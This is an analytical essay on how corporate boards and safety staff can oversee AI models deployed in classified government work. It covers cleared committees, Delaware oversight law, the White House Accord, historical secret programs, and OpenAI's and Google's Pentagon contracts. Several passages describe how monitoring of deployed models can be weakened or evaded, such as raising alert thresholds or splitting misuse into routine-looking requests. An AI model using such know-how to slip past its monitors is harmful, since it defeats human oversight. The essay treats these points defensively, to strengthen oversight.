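They can't take this to a committee meeting, because they need either the engineer or the chair of the board for a quorum, and neither is allowed to hear the evidence. If one of them attends but leaves for the classified part, the committee loses its quorum. Cubic's charter also lets the committee act by unanimous written consent, but two of the four members would be consenting to something they weren't allowed to read.

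Tarn could let the pair meet as a subcommittee. The full committee can give a subcommittee authority over one program without changing the ordinary quorum, and both charters permit this. This is a neater solution than lowering the quorum to two, which would also let any two members act for the committee on every other classified matter, including projects that all four are entitled to discuss. The committee should create the subcommittee before anyone is read in and state its powers in unclassified language, for example the power to see test results, order further tests and suspend delivery.

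If a two-member group's quorum is also a majority, both members must attend, so one illness can stop it from meeting. The members can also split evenly. Tarn could provide that either member may suspend delivery for 30 days and that both must agree to let it resume. An exclusion resolution's clause about adverse effect doesn't prevent this, because both directors have clearances and the board has not excluded them. Lockheed Martin allows a one-member subcommittee, which would preserve some oversight if one director resigned, but the remaining member would have no other director with whom to discuss what she saw.

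Who gets the two slots also matters. Of the six possible pairs among the four directors, only three include the safety chair, who understands model testing best. One pair, the engineer and the chair of the board, would leave the trust with no director inside the program, because the trust elected the other two, the safety chair and the former official. The committee should choose the nominees so that management doesn't pick its own overseers, though the government can still turn them down.

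When only two members have access to a program, the full committee loses its vote on it, and the other two members can't question the evidence or notice what the pair have overlooked. If the member who also sits on the audit committee doesn't have access, the reason for including her doesn't apply to that program. And if Tarn takes on a second program and a different pair gets access, there may be no director who can see that the same fault has appeared in both. Tarn could ask for one director to have access to every program, although that would concentrate a lot of knowledge and work in one person.

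A third slot would restore the quorum, as long as all three directors attended every meeting. Tarn should ask for it, especially if the government would otherwise give it to another executive.

### Lockheed's losses and the A-12

Lockheed Martin had a committee of this kind when it took large losses on some of its classified programs. Its *Proxy Statement* (2023) listed the committee's members. For 2024, the company reported about $2 billion in losses on classified programs in its aeronautics and missile businesses, about $1.7 billion of it in the fourth quarter. In July 2025 it announced a further $950 million loss on a classified aeronautics program. These contracts had fixed-price terms, under which the contractor pays for much of any overrun.

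Shareholders sued that month, alleging that Lockheed lacked effective internal controls over such contracts, failed to properly review the programs' requirements, technical difficulty and risks, and overstated its ability to deliver on time and within budget. The losses alone don't prove these allegations, because a company can bid too low on a difficult project even with good controls. Outsiders also can't tell whether the committee missed the problems or pressed management to admit them.

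Still, a committee of cleared, independent directors did not prevent nearly $3 billion in losses, and financial risk should be the easiest kind for such a committee to oversee, because accountants can check a program against its budget and schedule. Even if the work is secret, a large enough loss must eventually appear in the published accounts. A safety failure inside a compartment may never appear there. If an agency relies on a model's wrong answer in a secret operation, the company may not hear about it, and the contract may remain profitable. The losses show that cleared directors can't be counted on to prevent even visible failures, but they aren't evidence that anyone deployed an unsafe system.

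Oversight can fail even among people who have access, as it did with the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft that McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics were developing for the Navy as a special access program. In April 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the program was in reasonable shape. Within weeks, the contractors disclosed that they would exceed the contract's price ceiling and miss the first-flight date. Cheney canceled the aircraft in January 1991, and the contractors and the government fought over the cancellation in court until 2014.

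Chester Paul Beach Jr., a Navy lawyer, investigated and reported in November 1990 that the program managers in the Navy and at the contractors had been too optimistic, even though cost data available to them pointed to serious trouble. He blamed pressure to report good news, and expected similar failures to recur unless the culture changed. Secrecy made matters worse by limiting how many outsiders could check the managers' estimates, but it wasn't the only cause, because people who had the figures still gave their superiors too favorable a picture.

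Beach was investigating the Navy's management of a contract, not company boards. But a director who is read in and then relies on the program manager's slides could easily end up in Cheney's position. She needs to see the underlying test results and hear from someone with access whose pay and promotion don't depend on the program. For an AI model, that person should be able to run tests as well as read summaries of them. The A-12 was a failure of cost and schedule, so it supports this advice only by analogy. The analogy seems close to me, because a manager who hopes a late aircraft will catch up makes much the same mistake as one who hopes a worrying test result was a fluke.

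### Whether cleared directors are too close to the customer

Boards that need cleared directors quickly tend to recruit former generals, admirals and officials, who often already hold clearances. Critics worry that after careers inside the agencies that buy the work, these directors may share an agency's view of which risks are acceptable, know its officials socially, or hope to work with them again. Such a director on an AI company's committee might accept "the mission requires it" without asking for the test results.

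Lockheed's board is some evidence for the worry. In 2023, four of its 13 nominees had senior military or government experience, according to the Lockheed Martin proxy statement. The committee's members included Bruce Carlson, a retired Air Force general, and Joseph Dunford, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Today the committee has four members. Heather Wilson, the chair, is a former Secretary of the Air Force, and John Aquilino is a retired admiral. The other two came from business. John Donovan ran AT&T's communications arm, and Patricia Yarrington was Chevron's finance chief.

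The independence rules don't address this concern. The stock exchange's tests cover a director's ties to the company, so a retired general can be independent of Lockheed while remaining close to the service that buys its aircraft. The charter also requires that no relationship interfere with a member's judgment. That could include ties to a customer, but the board decides whether it does.

The argument for appointing former officials is that they already know how classified programs work, while someone from outside government might spend the first year learning the vocabulary. Former officials can tell when a program office is using secrecy to avoid an awkward question, and they know whom to call when a request for access stalls. An agency may also be more willing to trust them with one of a program's limited access slots.

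I think this is a good reason to have one or two former officials on the committee, but a poor reason to fill it with them. Donovan and Yarrington show that business people can serve on such a committee, and an AI company can start clearing a director with technical expertise well before it needs her. The company could also bar directors from overseeing contracts with any agency where they worked in the past few years. In the Tarn example, the former official and the safety chair make a better pair than two former officials would, because the official understands the customer and the chair understands the model.

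### The board committee in the White House Accord

Several AI companies have promised to set up a board committee that might fill this role. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

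The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) has the fullest public quotations from the accord. The committee is to receive reports from the teams running the controls and from the auditors, and to "ensure any issues identified are remediated". This is a stronger role than that of Lockheed's committee, which mostly reviews. But neither these quotations nor the summary in Crowell & Moring's law firm memo, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), mentions clearances or classified work.

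The Accord can be read as covering classified deployments. It calls for monitoring models "during training and deployment" and, in the passages quoted, makes no exception for government customers, so it would include a model on a Pentagon network. On this reading, a company whose committee can't receive reports about that network has not fully kept its promise.

A company could answer that the Accord is voluntary and doesn't override the security rules, so the committee is entitled only to what its members may lawfully see. It could add that the committee would catch most faults by overseeing the commercial version. That is plausible when the agency uses much the same model as everyone else, but much less convincing when the company has adapted the model for the agency, because the changes may have introduced faults that the commercial version doesn't have.

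An external auditor faces the same barrier, because it would need its own facility clearance, cleared staff and access to the project before it could examine a compartmented deployment. The Accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company could therefore hire an auditor without clearances, receive a favorable report on its commercial models, and truthfully tell its board that the audit found no problems, even though the audit hadn't covered the classified deployment.

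The Accord's reach is also limited because several companies involved in classified work did not sign it. Of the eight companies with classified-network agreements from May 2026, SpaceX (through xAI), OpenAI, Google and Nvidia signed, while Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Reflection did not. Palantir, whose platform gave classified users access to Claude, sent executives to the White House meeting but did not sign either, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Crowell & Moring notes that far more companies deploy advanced models than train them, and that it's unclear whether the deployers will adopt the Accord. When one company trains a model and another runs it on a classified network, the Accord may cover only the company that trained it.

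The document originally had no penalties or deadline, Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices* reported. After a meeting on December 3, the White House announced that the signatories had agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by January 31, 2027 to review compliance. The announced milestones don't mention security clearances for the committee's members.

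Some signatories already have committees that might fill this role. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, citing Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, reports that the company's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. This two-member committee would avoid Tarn's quorum problem if both directors could get access to a project, but if a program had only one slot, one director would have to oversee it alone. The issue is less pressing for Anthropic while the Pentagon is moving its classified work to other suppliers.

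On November 17, days after chief executive Jensen Huang resigned, Nvidia set up a committee on national security and export controls. The committee deals mainly with trade compliance, and Nvidia did not present it as a step under the Accord. But it will meet at least quarterly, and the company's national security and trade compliance teams will report to it directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Suzanne Nora Johnson?* (2026). Both features would suit a cleared committee at an AI company. The chair, Suzanne Nora Johnson, is a former vice chairman of Goldman Sachs, so Nvidia evidently didn't think the role required a former defense official.

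A signatory with classified contracts could use the January meeting to find out how much of its work the new committee can review. If the totals are unclassified, management could tell the committee how many classified deployments the internal team has tested, how many the auditor is cleared to examine, and how many at least one committee member may receive a full report on. If the last number is zero, the board needs to get clearances for some of the committee's members or connect the committee to a separate one made up of directors who already have them. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, and they could use those meetings to adopt a shared rule on classified deployments. This would make it harder for an agency to avoid a company's cleared directors by taking the work to a competitor.

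## What directors without access can still control

Directors who can't see classified work still have a director's ordinary powers and duties. In Delaware, they have a broad right to company information, a duty to maintain some way of hearing about serious risks, and permission to rely on colleagues. (SpaceX, xAI's owner, moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024, so its directors would have to check Texas law.) Delaware's courts developed these rules without secret contracts in mind, so applying them to classified AI work involves some guesswork.

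### The right to information

Under section 220(d) of the Delaware Code, a director may examine the company's books and "other corporate records" for a purpose reasonably related to her position. If the company refuses, she can go to the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, where the company must prove that her purpose is improper. Delaware narrowed the range of documents that shareholders may inspect in 2025 (Mayer Brown, *Delaware Law Alert*, 2025), but the new limits on what a court may order apply to shareholders' lawsuits and do not change the directors' provision.

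Courts take a director's right to information seriously. Jason Kalisman, a director of Morgans Hotel Group, asked in 2013 what his colleagues were planning and was told that nothing was under way. Days later, the company sent him hundreds of pages about a deal that the board would vote on the next day. Kalisman sued, and the company tried to withhold its lawyers' advice from him. In *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al.*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2013) described the right as "essentially unfettered in nature" and ruled that a company can't choose which directors receive information, and that the fear that Kalisman might misuse it wasn't a good enough reason to refuse him.

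Laster recognized three limits on a director's access to legal advice: an agreement made in advance, an openly formed board committee with its own lawyers, and a real conflict between the director and the company. A cleared committee most resembles the second. But how much such a committee must tell the other directors "has not been fully determined", he wrote. In a later case about WeWork, the court held that management can't decide on its own to bar a director from the company's privileged information, according to the National Law Review.

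These cases concerned lawyers' advice rather than state secrets. A Delaware court is very unlikely to order a company to show classified documents to an uncleared director, because federal law forbids it. The cases are more useful to directors seeking unclassified information about a secret project. Executives must withhold what the government has restricted, but a connection to a classified contract doesn't by itself justify withholding the price, the staffing or an unclassified test result.

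A director who suspects that management is withholding too much can ask for a list of the withheld records, sorted by reason. The government may have classified a record, limited it to people with access to a particular program, or restricted it in some other way. If a record is withheld only because management prefers not to share it, *Kalisman* is a strong argument for handing it over. The list can't mention an unacknowledged program, so a short list doesn't prove that little is being withheld.

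### The duty to have a reporting system

The Court of Chancery set out directors' duty of oversight in a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company, and the Delaware Supreme Court adopted its test in *Stone v. Ritter* ten years later. Directors breach the duty if they have "utterly failed" to set up any system of reporting or controls, or have set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, shareholders who sue must show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable* points out that a board can fall well short of best practice without being liable.

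The directors in *Stone* won even though their bank's employees had failed to report suspicious transactions and the bank had paid $50 million in penalties. The bank had a reporting system, and the shareholders conceded that the directors had received no warning signs.

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is a more worrying precedent for an AI company. Contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people, and a shareholder alleged that the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. The directors answered that government inspectors regularly visited the plants. Jones Day's *Delaware Court Reinforces Directors Oversight* (2019) recounts that the court rejected this argument because a company can satisfy its regulators even if its directors have no way of monitoring safety themselves.

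Directors of an AI company could easily make the same mistake by assuming that DCSA or the customer agency is watching the model. But DCSA inspects the company's security, and the customer agency presumably tests whether the model suits its mission. *Marchand* suggests that neither would replace the board's own reporting system.

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) concerned the two crashes of the 737 Max. According to the D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), the court found that the plaintiffs had sufficiently alleged that the board had no mechanism for overseeing safety before the Lion Air crash in October 2018 and ignored warning signs between that crash and the Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019. The court let most of the claims against the directors proceed and dismissed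 those against the officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*.

Neither court found that directors had broken their duty, because both were ruling on motions to dismiss, when a judge asks only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. Oversight claims also usually concern illegal conduct, and an agency can use a model dangerously without breaking the law. I think directors who set up an honest reporting system for classified deployments run little risk of paying damages, even if the system later fails. Directors would be in a worse position if the minutes showed that they reviewed the safety of every commercial product and knowingly left out the classified ones.

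### Relying on a committee that the board can't check

The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* allows a board to delegate almost all of its powers to a committee of one or more directors. A committee can't approve matters that the law requires shareholders to vote on, and it can't adopt, amend or repeal a bylaw. Uncleared directors can therefore protect their most important limits on classified work by putting them in the bylaws, where a committee of cleared directors can't relax them. A policy in an ordinary board resolution is less secure, because a committee with broad enough powers might be able to change it.

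The same law provides that directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or board committees. It makes no exception for reports they can't verify. But Skadden (2014) warned that, despite this wording, even a conscientious director could be left without adequate protection. That memo was about advice from bankers, which directors can read, unlike classified material they lack access to.

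No Delaware court appears to have decided whether directors may rely on a cleared committee when the law forbids them to check what the committee tells them. The best argument that they may is that boards often rely on work they can't check themselves. Few directors of an aircraft company could check an engineer's stress calculations, for example, and the law doesn't require them to. If the board chose capable people for the committee and had no reason to doubt them, its reliance looks like good faith.

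The aircraft company's directors could hire another engineer to repeat the calculations, but uncleared directors may not be able to arrange a similar check. The protection also covers information presented to the board. When the committee's entire report is "we have no concerns", the directors have very little to rely on. If no committee member has access to a project, the board receives no report on it and can't claim to have relied on one.

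A court would probably accept a board's reliance on a committee if the board had chosen the members carefully, set out their tasks in writing, and read and questioned their unclassified reports. I'm much less confident that a court would accept it if the board had appointed the committee and then stopped asking questions. A board that is protected from lawsuits may still not know whether the company's models are being used safely.

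### Project SHAMROCK

Companies have cooperated with secret programs for years without anyone senior reviewing what they had agreed to. From August 1945 until May 1975, three telegraph companies gave the government copies of international telegrams under a program called SHAMROCK. The Army started the program, and the National Security Agency (NSA) took it over in 1952. RCA Global and ITT World Communications provided nearly all their international traffic. Western Union International provided only certain foreign traffic, and stopped in 1972. In the program's last years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

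The Church Committee (1975), a Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies, reported that the companies had decided at the start not to keep any documents and had understood that the government would take only the messages of foreign intelligence targets. In its final report the next year, the committee wrote that the companies' lawyers had all advised against taking part in 1945, but the executives were willing to go ahead if the Attorney General would protect them. One official at ITT flatly refused. The Army's representatives then suggested to a vice president that ITT wouldn't want to be the only company that didn't cooperate, and ITT's president agreed to join.

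The companies sought fresh assurances from the Secretary of Defense in 1947 and 1949, and the committee found no sign that they asked again. Apart from the employees who handed over the material, only a few people at each company knew of the arrangement, mostly mid-level executives in charge of operations. They assumed it had been valid when their predecessors made it. No witness from the companies could recall senior executives reviewing the arrangement or anyone asking the NSA what it did with the telegrams.

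In the 1960s, RCA and then ITT began storing messages on magnetic tape. Until then, people had sorted the telegrams by hand, but by 1964 the NSA could search RCA's traffic electronically, including for the names of Americans on its watch lists. The companies apparently never learned of this. The only change they saw was that a courier now collected tapes, copied them and brought them back.

According to NSA documents, Western Union executives came across the program by accident in 1968, when a vice president found a microfilm machine in the transmission room. The company's president ordered his staff to find out whose it was. The NSA's courier told them he was from the Department of Defense and didn't know the basis for the arrangement. The copying continued until company officials "discovered" it again four years later.

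The committee's account concerns executives and doesn't establish what the boards knew. SHAMROCK was also an informal favor, without the contracts and clearances of today's AI deals. But an AI company could repeat its worst feature. A technical change gave the agency a new capability, and nobody at the company asked whether the old agreement covered it. A contract that lets an agency use a model to summarize documents may stay the same when the company replaces that model with one that can search databases and act on what it finds. A board should therefore treat a large gain in a model's capabilities as a reason to review the contract, even if the agency has asked for nothing new.

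### Joseph Nacchio and Qwest

Joseph Nacchio, chief executive of the telephone company Qwest until 2002, described the opposite situation, in which he refused a secret request. His account calls for caution because he gave much of it while defending himself against criminal charges. In court papers unsealed in 2007, he claimed that he had turned down a proposal the NSA made at a February 2001 meeting because he thought it was illegal, and that the agency then denied Qwest contracts he was expecting. His lawyer had earlier said that the government asked Qwest for customers' telephone records without a warrant or other legal process.

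No court found that the NSA had made the request or punished Qwest for refusing it, and Nacchio's conviction didn't depend on either claim. In April 2007, a jury convicted him on 19 counts of insider trading for selling Qwest shares while he knew undisclosed bad news about its finances. He had planned to argue, in part, that he expected secret government contracts to improve the company's results, but the judge restricted the classified evidence he could use. An appeals panel ordered a new trial in 2008 because of a ruling about an expert witness, but the full appeals court reinstated the conviction in 2009.

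The case is therefore poor evidence about the NSA, but it illustrates a problem for boards. A chief executive can justify an optimistic forecast by pointing to secret contracts that most directors aren't allowed to examine. If he has refused an agency's request, those directors may be unable to judge whether he was protecting customers or losing business for no good reason. Uncleared directors can at least insist that no revenue forecast or executive bonus depend on a classified contract unless an independent director with access has checked the claim.

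### What to settle before signing

Uncleared directors have the most influence before the company signs a contract, when the board can still decline without giving a classified reason. They should ask for an unclassified statement of what the agency may and may not use the model for. If that statement permits "any lawful use", directors should assume they are approving every lawful use, including those they can never be told about.

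Directors also need to know where the model will run. If it runs in the company's own cloud, cleared employees may be able to see alerts and change the model. If it runs on the agency's servers or through another company's platform, they may see nothing, and nobody could then write the reports the board expects. The contract should specify who operates the safeguards and who can change them. If the two sides share either role, it should also specify who decides when they disagree.

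Exit terms matter more to uncleared directors than to anyone else. To end a contract early, the company may have to prove that the agency broke it, and the proof may be classified, but the company can let a contract expire without proving anything. A one-year term, renewable only by a vote of the full board, would give uncleared directors a regular decision they can make using unclassified information. Agencies will prefer longer terms because they don't want to rebuild their systems every year. A two-year term with a long handover period might be a fair compromise, provided the agency can't keep running the model indefinitely afterwards.

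The full board should keep some decisions for itself, however much it delegates to the cleared committee:

- Starting classified work, or taking on a new customer agency.
- Renewing a contract, or widening its permitted uses.
- Supplying a model that the company has adapted for an agency, if it has previously supplied only its commercial models.
- Giving up the company's control over safeguards.
- Accepting a project to which no director will have access.
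- Setting the budget for cleared safety staff.
- Choosing and removing the members of the cleared committee.

Directors can vote on most of these without knowing what the agency intends to do. For example, they can decide that the company won't supply adapted models for any purpose until it employs six cleared testers. If even the need for a decision is classified, the cleared committee will have to make that decision within limits the full board has already set. Votes on company-wide rules are also the easiest to reconcile with an exclusion resolution.

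### Agreeing on an unclassified report

Once the contract is signed, the customer agency's classification guidance determines what the board may hear. The guidance comes with the contract and assigns a level to each kind of information. It might treat the contract's existence as unclassified, the number of users as Secret and the purpose of the work as Top Secret. The officials who write it aim to protect a mission and may never have considered whether a company can tell its directors how many safety alerts it received. If the guidance doesn't cover a figure, a careful security officer will withhold it.

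The company should therefore agree on the report with the agency before signing. It can draft the report with invented numbers and ask the agency to confirm in writing that every line is unclassified, whatever number appears there. A steady 40 alerts a quarter may reveal nothing, but an outsider could use a jump to 4,000 to work out when an operation took place. The agency should also approve the report as a whole, because Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if combining them reveals something new.

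If the agency objects to exact numbers, the company can offer to report ranges or to delay the numbers by one quarter. The USA Freedom Act of 2015 provides a precedent for ranges. It lets communications companies publish how many national security demands they receive in ranges that start at zero, such as 0 to 99, so readers can't tell whether there were any. This could help with unacknowledged programs, although a board that reads "0 to 4 projects without a director" learns very little. The agency may refuse even these ranges.

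The parties should also agree on how to handle numbers that become embarrassing. The facility security officer has to check each report before it reaches uncleared directors, but should remove a number only because it is classified. The officer should then keep the line and mark it "withheld", unless that marking would itself reveal classified information. Otherwise an embarrassing number could disappear without the directors noticing. The executive order forbids officials to classify information to hide violations of law or prevent embarrassment, and the company can challenge a classification it thinks is wrong.

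The agency should also know that people outside the board may see the report. Under section 220, shareholders with a proper purpose can inspect materials that a board received in connection with its decisions. The company can impose confidentiality conditions, but would be unwise to promise the agency that only directors will ever see the report.

### A quarterly report for Tarn AI

Suppose Tarn AI, the invented company whose nine-member board includes several uncleared directors, has agreed on such a report. All its classified projects are acknowledged, and the agencies have approved exact numbers. The directors receive this page in October:

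| Measure | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Classified deployments | 3 | 5 |
| Deployments running the exact version that safety staff tested | 3 | 3 |
| Cleared safety staff | 6 | 4 |
| Safeguard changes that agencies requested | 4 | 11 |
| Requested changes that Tarn refused | 2 | 0 |
| Safety alerts | 120 | 38 |
| Median days from alert to human review | 2 | 9 |
| Longest wait for review, in days | 6 | 41 |
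| Unresolved objections from safety staff | 1 | 1 |
| Projects no director is read into | 0 | 1 |

The fall in alerts per deployment, from 40 to fewer than 8, could reflect weaker monitoring, even if management presents it as good news. In the same quarter, Tarn accepted all 11 changes that agencies wanted to its safeguards, after refusing half of such requests the quarter before. If some of the 11 raised the threshold for an alert, the model may be behaving exactly as it did in June while the monitoring catches less. The directors can ask how many of the changes affected monitoring without asking what any of them were for.

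Tarn's staffing has also worsened, from two cleared safety employees per deployment in the spring to fewer than one now. That may explain why reviews take longer even though there are far fewer alerts. Two deployments run versions that the safety staff haven't tested. If one of them is also the project that no director can see, the board has no independent information about it. If the agencies allow it, the report should identify each deployment by an arbitrary letter so that directors can tell when several problems affect the same one.

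The single unresolved objection could be new, or it could be the one from the spring, which is now at least three months old. The total doesn't show which, so Tarn should also report the age of the oldest unresolved objection. It should report how many objections managers overruled as well, because overruling an objection lowers the total.

Misuse could be going on even if the next report is excellent and shows that safety staff have tested every version, a person reviews each alert within a day, no objections are outstanding and every project has a director with access. An official might ask the model to sort travel records and pick out people who attended a protest, through a series of requests that each look like routine office work. The safeguards would raise no alert, so there would be nothing to review and no delay to report. Or a reviewer might see an alert on the first day and close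 it because he doesn't know enough about the operation to see what is wrong, and this would appear in the report as a fast review.

For decades, a report like this on service and security would have shown no problems with SHAMROCK. The couriers returned the tapes promptly, usually on the same day, and the companies had no incidents to count. But the report would have left out what the NSA was looking for, which was the question that mattered.

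Tarn can make its figures harder to game by testing the monitoring itself. With the agency's permission, cleared safety staff could submit 50 requests each quarter that should trigger an alert, and report how many did. A second cleared reviewer could re-examine 20 randomly chosen closed alerts and report how often the two reviewers disagreed. If the safeguards caught 46 of the 50 test requests in June and 29 in September, the directors would know that the monitoring had weakened, whatever had happened to the number of alerts. These tests cover only the kinds of misuse the staff think of. To catch other kinds, the board depends on somebody with access who knows what the agency is doing and is willing to object.

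Directors can act on a bad number without proving what caused it. At Tarn, the uncleared directors could propose that the company not take on a sixth deployment until the cleared safety staff are back to six, the staff have tested all five current versions, and a director has access to the remaining project. If management can't meet those conditions before the next contract comes up for renewal, the board can let that contract expire. The uncleared directors could also ask the cleared committee to examine the 11 safeguard changes and report how many it would have refused.

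## Giving safety staff access and the power to stop a deployment

Safety staff who watch a model in use have the best chance of noticing when it fails or someone misuses it. On a classified network, they can watch only what the government lets them see. Staff who see a problem also need the power to act on it, or a way to reach someone who has that power.

### Clearance, access, control and stop authority

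A safety team overseeing a classified deployment needs four things, which come from different places:

| What the team needs | Who provides it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel clearance | The government | Receiving classified information up to a stated level |
| Access to the project | A cleared colleague who holds the information or, for a compartmented project, the government | Seeing how the agency uses this particular model |
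| Technical control | The contract, and whoever runs the servers | Changing the refusals, classifiers and monitoring |
| Stop authority | The company's own rules, within the limits of the contract | Blocking, suspending or ending the deployment |

Suppose an agency uses a model from Tarn AI, the invented company, to summarize reports about boats suspected of smuggling. A Tarn safety researcher with a Top Secret clearance and access to the project can read samples of the requests and answers, and can change the classifiers that screen them. She checks 200 summaries and finds nine in which the model confused two boats with similar names and placed one in a port it never visited. The classifiers miss these errors because they detect forbidden requests, not wrong answers to ordinary ones.

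She could set the classifiers to reject everything, which would stop the deployment within minutes. But Tarn's rules require the vice president for government business to approve any change that interrupts service, and the contract requires the model to be available 99 percent of the time. If she acted without approval, Tarn could dismiss her and the agency could accuse Tarn of breaking the contract. She has a clearance, access and technical control, but the vice president has the authority to stop the deployment, and his bonus depends on the contract.

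Tarn's head of safety must approve every model before release, but she has no security clearance, so nobody may tell her about the boats.

Unlimited power to halt the deployment would be risky in the researcher's hands too, because she might not know that the agency was using the summaries to direct a search that night. Tarn could instead let her act alone in ways that leave the agency with a working model, such as returning to the last version that passed its tests, blocking a new version, or adding a warning to every summary that names a boat. A full suspension would need the agreement of a senior person, who would have to answer within a fixed number of hours. The contract should permit all of these steps. Returning to an older version helps only if the fault is new, so the researcher also needs the warning and the suspension.

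### OpenAI's agreement of February 2026

OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of its classified deal with the Pentagon on February 28, 2026, the day after signing it, and updated the account on March 2. The company claims "full discretion" over its safety stack and says its models will run only in the cloud. Cleared engineers will help the government use the models, and cleared safety and alignment researchers will be "in the loop".

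A cloud-only model runs on central servers rather than on edge devices, such as a computer inside a drone. This makes technical control practical, because OpenAI can update its classifiers while the model is in service. Bloomberg Government noted that cloud systems are also easier to cut off if something goes wrong. But cloud deployment does much less to prevent the uses OpenAI wants to rule out. An unnamed source told The Verge that mass surveillance needs the cloud, and that much of the identification and tracking before a strike happens there (reported in Glover, 2026, *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*). OpenAI has not explained whether its staff could shut down the service without help from whoever operates the classified servers.

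The contract clauses that OpenAI quotes concern what the Pentagon may do with the models. OpenAI's claims about the safety stack and the cleared researchers appear only in its own description of the deal, so outsiders can't check how the contract words them.

Some of the quoted limits would be hard for a researcher to apply. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so she would have to know what the policy requires in that case. OpenAI says later changes in law or policy won't loosen the limits, because the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today. But the published clauses give a date for only one Pentagon policy, the January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. Safety staff would need a list of which versions apply.

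Under the language added in March, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". This covers personal data that the government buys. A researcher who sees an official upload a table of phone locations may not be able to tell whether the phones' owners are American, where the data came from, or what the official intends. She could check the exclusion of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies much more easily by looking at the list of user accounts, although an approved user could still pass the system's answers on. On March 3, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on the new language but had not formally signed it. Safety staff should therefore work from the signed contract rather than an announcement.

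OpenAI has not published how many researchers are in the loop. "In the loop" often means that a person approves each action before it takes effect, which would be impossible for a widely used model. The Washington Examiner reported that 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, in its first five months, though the classified networks presumably have far fewer users. Even if 10,000 officials each made 20 requests a day, ten reviewers spending a minute on each would get through 4,800 of the 200,000 requests in an eight-hour day, or 2.4 percent. OpenAI also says that the researchers will "help improve systems over time", which sounds more like periodic review.

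OpenAI also hasn't explained what the researchers see. They might see full requests and answers, only those that set off an alert, or only totals. The engineers who work alongside officials may see more, but their job is to make the project succeed, so the company shouldn't count them as overseers.

Two other omissions matter more to a board. OpenAI does not say whom a researcher may tell about a problem. If researchers may speak only to others with access to the project, the head of safety may never hear about the problem. OpenAI also doesn't identify anyone who can order a halt. It says that, as with any contract, it could terminate this one if the government violated the terms, and that it doesn't expect this to happen. The right to terminate would not help in the smuggling boats example, because the model is wrong but the agency has not violated the terms.

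OpenAI's discretion over its safety stack might fill this gap. Read broadly, that discretion would let the company set the model to refuse every request until the company had fixed the fault. The Pentagon could answer that it agreed to let OpenAI choose the safeguards on a working service, not to withdraw it. A company negotiating such a deal should get the agency to state which reading is right.

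Katrina Mulligan, who was OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, defended the reliance on technical controls in a post that Glover quotes, saying they are often more reliable than contract clauses. She wrote that the Pentagon's position was that OpenAI could build its models as it liked and refuse whatever requests it liked, but should not try to govern operational decisions through usage policies. She has a point, since a refusal takes effect immediately and a breach of contract can take years to prove. But a company that relies on refusals has to protect them. If OpenAI's account to The Intercept is right, the Pentagon has asked it to weaken them at least once, through the "minimal refusal rates" wording in an update to the 2025 prototype contract. Mulligan may have been describing a different negotiation, but safety staff should still review any clause about refusals before the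 company signs.

Glover also reports that Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, criticized the loose wording. She argued that it gives leaders flexibility and spares them from lying to employees if the Pentagon uses a model lawfully without their knowledge. If she is right, executives have a reason not to want a researcher to have full access, because the researcher might tell them something they would then have to act on.

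### What Google, xAI and Anthropic reportedly agreed to

Google's reported terms give its safety staff less control. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), citing The Information, reported that Google had agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Google's staff might operate the safeguards, but the government could tell them to loosen a setting. The Next Web quotes a clause saying the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. "Should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's March language. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called such language aspirational and complained that the company can't veto uses of its model.

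Much of the case against Google's deal depends on the veto clause. Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quotes the contract as denying Google "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". The reports appear to originate with The Information. Google has confirmed the deal, according to The Next Web, but the only classified-network contract in the papers Biddle published in September was OpenAI's. The quotation is credible, but no public document confirms it.

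If the quotation is accurate, Google can't object to a lawful choice of target or decide which lawful intelligence reports an analyst may summarize. The clause does not obviously stop Google from holding back an untested version or withdrawing one that invents facts, since those are decisions about the product. The Pentagon could argue that withdrawing a model mid-operation overrides an operational decision. The clause, as quoted, also leaves unclear who decides whether a use is lawful. Google could protect its safety staff by adding a sentence saying that the company decides whether a model is reliable enough to stay in service.

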